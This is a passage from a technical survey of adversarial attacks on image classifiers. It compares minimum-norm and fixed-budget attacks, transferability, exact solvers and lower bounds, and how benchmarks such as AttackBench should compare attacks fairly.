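Mura and colleagues timed both approaches on 128 CIFAR-10 images. One run of tuned FMN took about 5 seconds and reached a median ℓ∞ size of 0.053. APGD with a five-run budget search took 18 to 20 seconds and reached 0.054. The search started with the range 0 to 32/255. Its median was 0.062 after each of the first three runs and 0.054 after the last two, matching the tested budgets of 16/255 and 14/255. Five runs can locate the distance only to within 1/255, or 0.004. The difference between the FMN and APGD medians is smaller than that, so FMN's clear advantage in this test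 is speed.

Speed matters less if APGD finds shorter perturbations in other settings. In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, APGD with a search over the allowed perturbation size is competitive with the best minimum-norm attacks, even though the whole search is limited to 2,000 queries per image.

### Resizing the budget within one run

APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in July 2026, avoids the repeated runs. It combines APGD's gradient steps with FMN's way of choosing the radius. It computes the first radius from the margin and the dual norm of the margin's gradient. The radius then shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far after each success and grows after each failure, with adjustments that become smaller along a cosine curve.

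APGD sets its step size for a fixed radius, so APGDmin rescales the step size whenever the radius changes. If the radius falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the step size also falls by a fifth. At checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial image found so far. The ℓ1 version changes only some of the image's values at each step and projects exactly onto the set of images that satisfy both the radius and the pixel range.

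Scionis and colleagues score APGDmin only as part of a group of attacks, using a greedy procedure to divide a fixed number of queries among them. At each step, the procedure chooses the addition that brings the greatest improvement per query. Of 4,000 queries, APGDmin received 3,200 in the ℓ∞ norm, 2,900 in ℓ1 and 1,600 in ℓ2, counting its restarts and two different losses. The procedure favors attacks that succeed where the others do badly, so these shares show that APGDmin is useful in a group, but not that it is the best single attack.

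### Why minimal perturbations seldom fool another model

A perturbation transfers if it was made for one network, the source, and also fools another, the target. A minimal perturbation ends on the source's decision boundary, so even a small difference between the two networks can stop it from fooling the target.

The two-pixel linear classifier shows that a minimal perturbation can fail to transfer even when the source and target models differ only slightly. The source has w = (3, 4) and a margin of 2, and its shortest perturbation is (−0.24, −0.32). Suppose the target has w = (4, 3) and the same margin on this image. The perturbation lowers the target's margin by 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92, leaving a margin of 0.08, so the target's label doesn't change. Making the perturbation 5% longer would fool both classifiers. Overshoot adds unnecessary length when measuring distances, but it helps a perturbation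 transfer, as does a positive κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

*HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest perturbation that transfers from a source network to a target network. The attacker has full access to the source but can only submit images to the target and observe the label. HORNET also searches over the budget, but it tests for success on the target. It runs a fixed-budget attack on the source, submits the result to the target, and doubles the budget until the target gives a wrong label. It then bisects. Each test uses one query to the target, and the experiments allowed about 20 per image. Running the attack on the source uses no target queries.

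The next table gives success rates for ℓ∞ perturbations made on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The stepwise search, an earlier method, tries budgets from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.02. Like HORNET, it uses projected gradient descent.

| Attack | Source itself | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | Defence that masks gradients | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
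| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Fast minimum-norm | 100% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Stepwise search | 100% | 66.8% | 99.9% | 59.0% | 74.9% |
| HORNET | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |

The minimum-norm attacks almost never transfer. DeepFool produces longer perturbations than the other two and transfers slightly better to all four targets, as one would expect if extra length helps.

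The comparison with HORNET is less informative than the gap suggests, because the minimum-norm attacks received no feedback from the target. A fairer baseline would use the same 20 queries to lengthen a minimal perturbation until it fooled the target. HORNET also had practically no size limit, since its largest ℓ∞ budget was 1, which allows any image. Its success rates are therefore weak evidence of how visible the changes are.

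The sizes that Wu and colleagues report for the adversarially trained target are also hard to believe. Their appendix gives medians of 0.003 to 0.006 for HORNET with four attacks. Mura and colleagues attacked what appears to be the same network with full access to its gradients, and their best median was 0.048. Their strongest configuration still left the network with 68.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. A median of 0.006 would mean that attacks using gradients from a different network succeed on about half of the images at a fifth of that budget, so an error in the table is more likely.

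Wu and colleagues combined HORNET with 41 implementations of fixed-budget attacks and tested more than 1,700 configurations across all norms on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Transfer success varied widely by norm. When HORNET with APGD transferred adversarial examples from an ordinary ImageNet network to three adversarially trained ones, it succeeded on 75% to 91% of images in ℓ2 but on only 10% to 41% in ℓ1.

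HORNET can also attack every available network except the target and keep the smallest perturbation that transfers. Using several source networks this way helped most against difficult targets. With projected gradient descent in ℓ∞, it raised the success rate from 69.5% to 99.3% against a CIFAR-10 defence that adds random noise, and from 53.5% to 98.6% against one that tries to clean the image first. With APGD on three CIFAR-10 targets, the budget search came close to its final success rates and perturbation sizes after only five to seven queries per image.

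## How far the perturbations found are from the true minimum

An attack's result is only an upper bound on the minimum distance, so researchers need the exact minimum or a proven lower bound to measure the attack's error. They can compute the exact minimum only for small networks, and lower bounds for large ones are usually loose.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier labels any input within distance ε of x differently from x. Finding the minimal distance is at least as hard, because comparing it with ε would answer that question. One run of the network is enough to check a proposed adversarial example, but finding one is hard because the question can encode 3SAT, a classic logic problem.

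3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Marro and Lombardi turn the list into a network with one input per variable, where a value above 0.5 means true and any other value means false. The original input is 0.5 everywhere and ε is 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, so the attack can reach every input with values between 0 and 1. The network assigns the original input to class 0, and any other input to class 1 if it satisfies all the conditions and to class 0 otherwise. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

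A ReLU network can compute such conditions because two units make a switch. If μ is the smallest gap between two values that the computer can represent, then

(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ)) / μ

is 0 when z is zero or negative and 1 when z is positive. An "and" checks whether two such outputs add up to 2, and an "or" checks whether they add up to at least 1.

A polynomial-time algorithm for attacking every ReLU network would thus solve 3SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, so a trained network may be easier to attack than one built from a logic problem. Polynomial-time exact methods also exist for some restricted kinds of classifier.

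### How a solver finds the minimum

A ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear. Finding the smallest ℓ1 or ℓ∞ perturbation for that on/off pattern is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The smallest result over all patterns is the exact minimum, but a network with 50 units already has about 10^15 patterns.

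Suppose a network has one unit and the margin m(x) = 1 − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). At the input (0.3, 0.4), the unit is off and the gradient is zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. An exact solver considers both states of the unit. The margin is always 1 when the unit is off, but it reaches zero at x1 + x2 = 1.5 when the unit is on. The smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches this line raises both inputs by exactly 0.4.

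Mixed-integer solvers avoid checking most patterns. They give each unit a variable b, which is 0 for off and 1 for on. If the unit's input a is known to lie between l (negative) and u (positive), its output z must satisfy

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ ub, z ≤ a − l(1 − b)

These conditions force z = a when b is 1 and z = 0 when b is 0. The solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the minimum distance. It then fixes b to 0 or 1 for one unit at a time and drops any branch whose lower bound exceeds the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation known so far. That length is an upper bound on the minimum distance. When the two bounds meet, the solver has proved the minimum. If it runs out of time first, the minimum still lies between them.

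Given a distance, Reluplex, a satisfiability-based solver, either returns an adversarial example within that distance or proves that there is none. Repeating this with bisection narrows down the minimum distance. A budget search with projected gradient descent works similarly, except that projected gradient descent can fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack against exact answers

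In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ℓ1 and ℓ∞ versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They tested an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights, fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy, and an adversarially trained version of it. They attacked ten images towards each of the nine wrong classes, giving 90 cases per network and norm. Each search for the minimum perturbation started from the attack's result and stopped once the upper and lower bounds were less than 0.001 apart.

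| Network and norm | Cases solved | Average distance, attack | Average distance, exact | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the improvement over individual cases, so it differs from the ratio of the two average distances. Six solved cases are too few to support the 34.9%. The ℓ1 norm slows the solver because it requires an extra ReLU unit for each of the 784 pixels.

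The solved cases are also not a random sample, because the solver finished mainly where the boundary was close. On the standard network in ℓ∞, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the solved cases and 0.063 for all 90, which implies about 0.078 for the 52 unsolved ones. The gap between the attack's distance and the true minimum is unknown for the unsolved cases.

In many cases, the exact minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the perturbation the attack found. Carlini and colleagues found that the errors clustered by image. For an image of the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact minimum was 21% to 47% shorter, depending on the target class. For most targets, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a poor local minimum. The attack converged to the true minimum when it began with a small step towards it, but random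 first steps helped little, so restarts do not reliably remove this direction error.

The attack estimated the ratio between the two networks' average minimal perturbation sizes more accurately than it estimated either average. On the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks in ℓ∞, adversarial training raised the exact average from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's averages were 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

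### Seven attacks on 18 small networks

Marro and Lombardi ran a larger comparison with untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. They used three network designs per dataset and trained each in three ways: normally, adversarially, and adversarially with extra measures that make the network easier for a solver to handle. The 18 networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver, computed the exact distances, and the whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

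The next table shows how much each attack's average distance exceeded the exact one. The basic iterative method is closely related to projected gradient descent. The fixed-budget attacks all used a budget search.

| Attack | Excess, MNIST | Excess, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
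| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Shortest result from all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

The Brendel-Bethge attack's 509% excess is largely due to its settings. A second configuration, with fewer iterations but a step size 100 times larger, reduced it to 51%. Even an attack that is mediocre on its own can improve the combined result of several attacks. On MNIST, leaving out the Brendel-Bethge attack raised the combined excess from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than leaving out any other attack, although four of the others had a smaller or similar excess on their own.

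The shortest perturbation found was within 1/255 of the exact distance for 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. A faster set of configurations took about eight hours on a desktop computer and did almost as well, exceeding the exact distance by 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10.

These averages exclude the images for which the solver could not prove a minimum, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and 44% for one CIFAR-10 network. If those images are also harder for attacks, the true average gap is larger.

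Marro and Lombardi point out that a predictable overestimate does little harm, because one can correct for it. A straight line fitted to the combined attack distances explained over 99% of the variation in the exact ones. But the fit can be good even when the gap is large. On CIFAR-10, random noise gave distances that were 13 times too long and still explained 91% of the variation. The gap was larger after adversarial training than after normal training for all six designs, in one case 8.8% instead of 4.5%. A correction fitted to one network may therefore be wrong for another.

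### Lower bounds from a Lipschitz constant

If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance s changes the margin by at most Ls. An input with margin m must therefore move at least m/L to reach the boundary. This gives a certified lower bound without a search through the on-off patterns.

In the ellipse example, the margin at (1, 0.5) is 2. DeepFool's first step, after a line search, reached the boundary at a distance of 0.353, so the minimum cannot be larger. Within that distance of the starting point, the gradient's length is at most 7.12, so L = 7.12 is valid there and gives a lower bound of 2/7.12 = 0.281. The minimum therefore lies between 0.281 and 0.353, and the attack's perturbation is at most 26% too long. The true minimum is 0.350, so the perturbation is only 1% too long, and most of the gap between the bounds comes from the lower bound being too low.

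A simple way to get a valid L for a neural network is to take the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, and multiply these factors together. The product assumes that one perturbation is stretched by the largest factor in every layer, which rarely happens. With 28 layers and a factor of 1.5 per layer, L is about 85,000, and a margin of 1.1 guarantees a distance of only 0.000013. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is one of several works on finding better values of L, which give a valid bound only if they are provably not too low.

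### A guarantee that holds near the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error*, derive a bracket from a single line search. They follow the gradient direction from x in a straight line and measure the distance t to the first boundary crossing. If d is the true ℓ2 distance and x is close enough to the boundary, then

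d ≤ t ≤ ρd, for a chosen ρ between √2 and 2

The true distance is then at least t/ρ, and the direction error of this perturbation is at most 100(ρ − 1)% of the minimum.

The proof assumes a smooth score, a boundary of limited extent and a gradient that is not zero anywhere on the boundary. Close to such a boundary, the gradient at x differs by less than some angle α from the gradient at the nearest boundary point. The nearby boundary also stays within a thin slab around its tangent plane, extending cos(2α)·d to each side. The straight line has to cover a perpendicular distance of at most (1 + cos 2α)d to leave the slab on the far side. Because the line may be tilted by α, its length is at most

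(1 + cos 2α)d / cos α = 2d cos α

so ρ = 2 cos α. At the limit of 45 degrees, the slab has no thickness and the bound is √2, the exact ratio for a flat boundary approached at that angle.

The requirement that a point be close enough to the boundary is hard to meet. Brau and colleagues show that ρ = 1.461 is a good choice, with a guaranteed radius of 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by the greatest curvature there. In the ellipse example, the gradient length falls to 4 at the pointed ends and the curvature reaches 8, so the guarantee extends at most 0.067 from the boundary. The starting point is 0.350 away, so the theorem does not cover it, although the inequality still holds there, with t/d = 1.01.

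Nobody knows these extreme values for real networks, and ReLU networks are not smooth. Brau and colleagues suggest treating a ReLU network as a rounded version of a smooth function, but a smooth function that closely follows a crease must curve strongly there, which would make the guaranteed radius very small.

They therefore estimated the radius from data, using networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They treated the length of the shortest perturbation found by DeepFool, DDN and a slow penalty attack as the true distance. For images fairly close to the boundary, the straight-line distance exceeded this reference by the following amounts.

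| Dataset | Straight line, average | Reference, average | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.467 | 1.172 | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.385 | 0.255 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.483 | 0.283 | 71% |
| Traffic signs | 1.667 | 1.204 | 38% |

An earlier version of the paper put the radius for ρ = 1.461 at 0.59 for MNIST, 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.58 for traffic signs. Brau and colleagues tested these values by running four attacks with a budget of t/ρ, which should fail on every image inside the radius. The attacks all failed on MNIST and traffic signs, but succeeded on one or two images from the other datasets. The reference distances are themselves upper bounds, so the true ratios may be larger and the true radii smaller. Without a proven radius, t/ρ is only an estimate and cannot certify robustness.

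### From small networks to large ones

Croce and Hein consider that mixed-integer solving takes too much computation for large, normally trained networks. WideResNet-28-10, which appears in many attack comparisons, has about 36 million parameters, over 400 times as many as the largest network that Marro and Lombardi solved.

DeepFool's results show that a gap measured on small networks can't safely be assumed to hold for larger ones. On the small CIFAR-10 networks, it was the most accurate single attack, exceeding the true minimum by 6%. On a standard WideResNet-28-10, its median perturbation was two to three times as long as the best attack's. The first result is for ℓ∞ and the second for ℓ2, but the change of norm is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Most of the small networks have only one hidden layer, so their gradients have less opportunity to change direction.

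Network size alone may not explain the gap. Among the normally trained MNIST networks, the one with 79,510 parameters had the smallest combined gap, 1.5%, while two networks with about 3,000 parameters had gaps of 3.4% and 4.5%. The networks also differ in design, so these figures do not establish a trend that can be extended to networks with millions of parameters.

For large networks, the main evidence about the gap to the true minimum is agreement between attacks that search in different ways. SuperDeepFool, ALMA, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and the fast minimum-norm attack reached almost the same median length on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50. On the robust MNIST network, their longest median was more than 2.5 times their shortest, so at least one attack was far from the minimum. Agreement makes a large gap less likely but doesn't rule it out, because all four attacks follow local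 gradients and could miss the same nearby adversarial example. The Carlini-Wagner attack missed nearby examples for one target class after another on the image of the 9.

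## What a fair comparison of attacks has to hold equal

Nobody knows the true minimal perturbations for large networks, so researchers compare attacks with one another. The outcome depends on the measure they choose and on how much computation, tuning and post-processing each attack receives. Cinà and colleagues built the AttackBench benchmark because papers kept reporting that new attacks beat earlier ones, but each paper used different models, code and amounts of computation.

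### What the usual measures hide

Suppose two attacks, A and B, find perturbations of these sizes for four images, all of which the classifier originally labels correctly.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Shorter of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Papers on fixed-budget attacks usually report the success rate at one budget. At a budget of 0.45, A succeeds on two images and B on one. At 0.7, B succeeds on all four and A still only two, so which attack does better depends on the budget. For their ℓ∞ tests, Brendel and colleagues chose a budget for each model at which the best attack left about 50% accuracy. This avoids budgets at which every attack succeeds or every attack fails, but it still compares the attacks at only one budget per model.

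Another option is to fix the success rate and report the budget an attack needs to reach it. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) breaks known attacks into components and recombines them into 576 attacks. It first ranks them on MNIST by the budget at which accuracy falls below 1%. DeepFool and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) never reached that level, so their budgets counted as infinite and they ranked 136th and 137th out of 192 ℓ2 attacks. The paper concludes that the measure is crude, since both attacks had cut accuracy steeply at budgets close to zero.

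Minimum-norm attacks are usually compared by the median size of their perturbations. B's median is 0.55 and A's is 0.70, although A found the shorter perturbation for two of the four images. The median also doesn't reflect results on the most resistant images, so B's would still be 0.55 if it had failed on image 4. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced ALMA, therefore gives success rates beside its medians. In its ℓ1 tests on ImageNet, running the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) for 1,000 iterations instead of 100 lowered the median from 8.43 to 7.58, but also lowered the success rate slightly, from 94.3% to 93.9%.

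If the mean covers only successful attacks, an attack can look better because it failed on some images. If A had failed on images 3 and 4, its mean would have dropped from 0.7 to 0.3, below B's 0.525. Counting each failure as some maximum size would fix this, but someone then has to choose the maximum.

Brendel and colleagues also plot the median perturbation size against the number of queries, and select the best settings separately for each point on the curve. The curve shows what a well-tuned attack can reach with any given number of queries, but no single run follows it. Pintor and colleagues use similar curves, and measure an attack's speed by the number of queries it needs to come within 10% of the median size it reaches after 1,000 queries. An attack that quickly settles on large perturbations does well on this measure, so the speed is informative only together with the final size.

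### The attack frontier and the optimality score

AttackBench scores the whole robustness curve. For each input x, it takes the shortest perturbation that any attack in the pool found:

d*(x) = min d_a(x), with the minimum over all attacks a in the pool

The robustness curve of these distances, ρ*(ε), is the attack frontier. It reaches zero at a budget ε₀, which is the largest distance on the frontier. The area under an attack's own curve up to that point is

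A_a = ∫ ρ_a(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀

With A* for the area under the frontier, the optimality score is

score_a = (ρ(0)ε₀ − A_a) / (ρ(0)ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ(0) is the model's accuracy on unperturbed images, so ρ(0)ε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds within ε₀. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack whose curve matches the frontier everywhere scores 1. The AttackBench paper prints ρ(ε₀) instead of ρ(0), although its explanation refers to the clean accuracy. Scionis and colleagues print ρ(0). An attack's global score is the average of its scores over several models.

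The area equals the average distance over all images, with every distance above ε₀ (0.7 in the example) counted as ε₀. The score therefore depends on how far below ε₀ an attack gets on each image.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Attack A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Attack B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.78 |

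A beats B despite its worse median because the score doesn't distinguish between perturbations past the frontier's end. A's perturbations of 1.0 and 1.2 both count as 0.7, as if A had failed on those images. AttackBench therefore also reports the success rate with no limit on perturbation size. Without a limit, an attack should always succeed, so a rate below 100% suggests a bug or a search that got stuck.

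The hardest image has a large influence on the scores because it determines ε₀. If a fifth image needs a perturbation of 3.0 under both attacks, A's long perturbations now count in full, and B leads by 0.98 to 0.91. A large ε₀ also pushes all scores towards 1, which makes the differences between attacks look small.

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* had already proposed ranking attacks by the area between their curves and that of a reference, the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which uses whichever attack leaves the lowest accuracy at each budget. AttackBench's frontier can be lower because it picks the best attack for each image. Suppose one attack finds perturbations of size 0.2 and 0.6 on two images, and another finds 0.6 and 0.2. Their curves are identical, so combining them budget by budget gives the same curve, but the frontier uses 0.2 for both images.

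Croce and Hein used a simpler measure of this kind. At each of five budgets per model, they measured the gap between the accuracy under a given attack and the lowest accuracy that any attack reached. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, the gap averaged 1.25 percentage points for FAB and 1.85 for projected gradient descent. But FAB's largest gap was 17.1 points, compared with 10.7 for projected gradient descent. A global optimality score is also an average, so it can hide a failure on one model in the same way.

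### Why every attack needs the same final search

Now suppose someone uses a line search to shorten all four of B's perturbations by 20% but leaves A's alone. B's sizes become 0.24, 0.40, 0.48 and 0.56, and the frontier ends at 0.56. B now scores 0.93 and A 0.87, so the order has reversed, although B's perturbations point in the same directions as before.

Shortening A's perturbations by 20% as well would restore the original scores of 0.89 and 0.78, because multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the score unchanged. But a real line search shortens some attacks' perturbations much more than others'. In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, it shortened DeepFool's median perturbations by 15% to 19% and hardly shortened those of attacks that already end near the boundary. A 20% reduction for one attack alone is therefore only slightly larger than what happens in practice.

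A fair comparison should either give every attack the same final search or report every attack with and without it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report both in their appendix. The results without the search show how each program performs as released, and the results with it come closer to comparing the directions alone.

A fair comparison also has to include the line search in each attack's compute. Ten forward passes add only 0.5% to a run of 2,000 passes. SuperDeepFool needs about 25 gradients per image on a standard CIFAR-10 network, or roughly 50 passes, so the same search adds 20%. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measure compute in gradients, which leaves out the search's forward passes.

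AttackBench keeps the best point that each attack submits to the model but does not add a line search. DeepFool's overshoot therefore stays in its benchmark results, while FAB already removes most of its own. A low score for DeepFool reflects both kinds of excess length.

### Counting passes instead of iterations

Attacks differ widely in how much work they do per iteration. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* counts the passes each attack used per image. The figures below are averages over three CIFAR-10 networks. The elastic-net attack ran in ℓ1 and the others in ℓ2.

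| Attack | Setting | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA, DDN, FMN | 1,000 iterations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 1,000 iterations | 2,001 | 10,000 |
| Elastic-net | 9 searches of 1,000 | 4,284 | 2,146 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 9 searches of 10,000 | 78,081 | 78,079 |
| Targeted APGD | with budget search | 5,345 | 5,321 |

Each iteration of FAB needs ten backward passes because it computes a gradient for each of the ten classes. Croce and Hein count only one backward pass, for a total of three passes per iteration, so they gave projected gradient descent 1.5 times as many iterations to equalize the compute. With ten backward passes, an iteration of FAB takes 12 passes, so they should have given projected gradient descent six times as many iterations.

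Their timings also suggest that they underestimated how much computation FAB needs. With 100 starts each on CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent took about half as long for a single budget as FAB took for its whole run. FAB was faster overall only because one run covered all five budgets.

A fair comparison also counts the passes used by restarts and inner searches. In the ALMA paper's tests on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD and ALMA both reached a median ℓ2 size of 0.38, but APGD used 10,666 passes, including its budget search, while ALMA used 2,000. Counting only APGD's final run would have missed most of that difference.

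The amount of computation an attack uses can also depend on the model. AutoAttack stops on an image once one of its four attacks succeeds, so it finishes quickly on weak models. On the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held out for testing, it used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image in ℓ∞.

The ALMA paper prefers passes to running time because passes don't depend on the hardware or on how well the code is optimised. However, the same number of passes can take very different amounts of time. In AttackBench's ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, APGD made 1,530 passes in 712 seconds, while the primal-dual attack PDPGD made 1,984 in 285 seconds. When both processed one image at a time, APGD was faster, taking 10.0 seconds to PDPGD's 12.4, so much of the difference comes from how well each program handles batches.

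*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* scores an attack by adding θ times its computing time to the perturbation's size. Setting θ = 0 ignores time, and larger values suit attackers with little computing power. Each θ gives a single ranking, but that ranking also depends on the hardware. Reporting size and passes separately lets readers make their own trade-off.

### The same stopping point, images, settings and code

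An attack should get credit for the best point it visited, even if its program returns a different one. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the versions of projected gradient descent in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the run, even when the model gave that point the original label and had misclassified an earlier one. A wrapper that records the best point during the run fixes this. For a minimum-norm comparison, the best point is the misclassified one closest to the original image.

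All attacks must also be tested on the same images and restricted to the same pixel range. For the two-pixel classifier with a dark second pixel, the shortest perturbation within the range has length 0.54, but an attack that ignored the range could return 0.40. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues clip SuperDeepFool's images to the legal range for this reason. Images that the classifier already gets wrong must also be counted the same way for every attack. If they make up a tenth of the test set, counting their distances as zero gives a mean 10% lower than leaving them out.

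Tuning is harder to equalise. Croce and Hein tried six step sizes for projected gradient descent and chose the one that worked best on average for each norm, while FAB used the same settings in every norm. Pintor and colleagues found that FMN performed about as well as the best attacks when they tuned every attack separately for each image, and outperformed the others in many more cases when each attack had to use one setting for the whole dataset. Choosing the best of several settings for each image means running the attack several times per image, so a comparison of computation should count all of those runs.

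Finally, an attack may do badly because its code is faulty. The ALMA paper measured perturbations by a formula for perceived colour difference, and its rival, PerC-AL, did badly. PerC-AL's original code turned out to contain errors in that formula, which produced wrong distances and gradients. The paper also left out the Brendel-Bethge attack because the official program kept crashing. When possible, a comparison should use the original code, or a copy that reproduces its results, and test several versions if they disagree. AttackBench does this on a large scale and found coding errors and large differences between versions of the same attack.

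### How AttackBench enforces its limit

AttackBench allows each attack up to 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps with one forward and one backward pass each. It enforces this limit without editing the attacks by wrapping the model in a program that the attacks call in place of the model. The wrapper counts every forward and backward pass for each image and stores the smallest successful perturbation.

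Once an image has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct label for every further input and sets all gradients to zero. The attack can keep running without crashing, but it can't make more progress on that image. The wrapper handles each image separately, so others in the same batch may still have passes left.

Most attacks run with their default settings. Carlini and Wagner's attack would need far more than 2,000 passes, so Cinà and colleagues shortened it to fit. If it still makes nine searches, each has about 110 steps instead of 10,000. Fixed-budget attacks split the same allowance of passes among ten runs of a search over perturbation budgets, which leaves about 100 steps per run. The search starts at a budget of 1 in ℓ2 and 1/255 in ℓ∞. One library's copy of APGD makes five random starts instead of the original's one, so it runs out of passes before it can explore smaller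 budgets.

AttackBench identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from its pixel values. Any change to the image changes the code, so researchers can confirm that they tested the same images without redistributing them. The developers of a new attack only need to submit its distances. AttackBench then updates the stored frontier where the new distances are shorter and recalculates every attack's score without rerunning the older attacks.

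### Objections to the limit, the settings and the pool

A low limit penalises attacks that start slowly. In the ALMA paper's ℓ1 tests on ImageNet, ALMA's median perturbation after 100 iterations was 19.79, more than twice FMN's 8.43. After 1,000 iterations, the medians were 12.10 and 7.58, so FMN's lead had shrunk. Cinà and colleagues consider 1,000 steps sufficient for convergence, and many papers use that number, but it may not be enough for an attack that divides its steps among nine searches. In the ALMA paper, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the same median on CIFAR-10 with about 16,000 passes as with 156,000, but AttackBench allows only about 2,000.

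To check whether the limit cut an attack short, *Indicators of Attack Failure* treats a run as unfinished if the last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the attack's loss. Scionis and colleagues record the perturbation size every ten queries, which shows how an attack would have done under any lower limit.

Default settings can make an attack look weaker than it is. When Mura and colleagues re-evaluated 12 robust models with a tuned version of FMN, they found smaller perturbations. Testing with defaults is still defensible because most users run them and tuning takes extra computation. For example, 32 full trial runs on 128 images would add about four runs per test image to a test of 1,000 images, but only 0.4 to a test of 10,000. A benchmark could give every attack the same tuning allowance and use separate images for tuning.

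The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool. In the example after the line search, B leads A by 0.93 to 0.87. If we add a third attack that finds 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.45, the frontier ends at 0.45 and A leads B by 0.86 to 0.74, although neither attack has changed. The third attack scores only 0.14. A score is therefore meaningful only for a named pool, so one can't compare AttackBench scores directly with those of Scionis and colleagues, who used a different pool.

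Cinà and colleagues try to make the frontier more reliable by including over 100 implementations, and Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool so that later results remain comparable. The score is still relative to the attacks considered, not to a proven worst case. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* acknowledges this limitation in its own measure.

Some attacks stop before using all the passes they are allowed. In AttackBench's ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10, one implementation of DeepFool used an average of 511 of its 2,000 passes. The benchmark reports the number of passes used, but using fewer does not improve the score. A tester could use the remaining passes for a line search or random restarts, but would then be testing a modified attack.

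Scionis and colleagues point out that when several attacks share a fixed number of queries, dividing the queries equally wastes some of them, because some attacks rarely improve after the first 100 or 200. For ℓ0, their greedy procedure gives FMN 200 of 4,000 queries and gives most of the rest to σ-zero and its restarts. An attack that stops improving early can therefore add to the combined result with few queries, even if its own score is low.

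## What large comparisons under a common budget found

AttackBench covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Cinà and colleagues ran them on the full CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 2,000 passes per image. They report 815 experiments, but their itemised counts add up to 650, so the number of implementations is the safer measure of the benchmark's size. AttackBench tests programs that people already use, whereas the 576 attacks in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* were mostly new combinations of components.

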